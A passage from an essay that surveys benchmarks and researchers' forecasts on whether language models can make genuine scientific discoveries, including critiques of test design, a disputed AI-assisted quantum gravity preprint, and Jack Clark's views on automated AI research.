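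*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) reports that models recovered some results from after their training cutoffs, and recovered more when a larger share of the facts in their training data appeared only once. Since the test required exact target outputs, people had already decided what form a discovery would take. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues remove the technical terms from known discoveries and present them as puzzles, but whoever writes a puzzle has already identified the question to be solved.

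ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) avoids the problem of leaked history by inventing worlds with hidden rules. It tests whether models can infer new rules or only variations on what they have seen. One of its benchmarks counts the best of three runs in each world, which makes a model look more reliable than it is. An agent that succeeds in a third of its runs would succeed in at least one of three runs about 70 per cent of the time.

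### What researchers expect

Hassabis expects human-level AI within five to eight years, but HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* reports that he does not think current systems generate hypotheses of Einstein's calibre. Wolf similarly told Fortune that he expected current systems to fall short of the scientific discoveries some leading laboratories hope for (Nolan, 2025, *AI is more likely to create a generation of ‘yes-men on servers’*). The mathematical results of 2026 make Wolf's forecast look too cautious. But they mostly answer existing questions, so they don't refute his view that science needs people who question what everyone else has missed.

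According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who created the ARC reasoning tests, argues that larger models are not enough and that AI should combine deep learning with symbolic search. He pointed out that GPT-4.5, now an old model, did badly on ARC, while systems that adapted themselves to each new problem made major progress. But even a high score on ARC wouldn't show that a model can invent a framework.

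Google DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli (2026) is more hopeful. He expects agents to generate novel hypotheses while people become "the architects of profound questions". This still leaves the choice of questions to people, and the physicist Suvrat Raju says that current models lack the scientific taste to choose one worth studying, according to Sky News Arabia. In The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, John Sous of Yale expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem but says it is "not clear yet" whether AI can run research from start to finish.

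One recent claim comes closer to a new physical theory. In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran published an 83-page preprint on quantum gravity after working extensively with GPT-6 Astra. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim found problems caused by the AI, and that another critic, Peter Woit, called the work a "publicity stunt". Even if the theory survives review, someone would still have to establish which of its ideas came from the model.

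Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, doubts that automated AI research needs radical ideas. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) gives a more than 60 per cent chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He also writes that AI "cannot yet invent radical new ideas", and cites the Transformer as an example of one that came from humans. In his view, most progress comes from enlarging a system, seeing what breaks and repairing it. Agents are already good at some of this work. On one task, Claude Mythos Preview sped up the training of a small language model 52-fold, while a person would need four to eight hours to speed it up fourfold.

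Clark's argument is plausible for engineering, but his forecast also depends on how often progress needs something like the Transformer. Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed to get two papers accepted, and in *Import AI 467* Clark treats this as a sign that self-improvement may take longer. He also says it remains to be seen whether AI can ask its own questions. If it can't, he still expects AI to advance itself, but more slowly.
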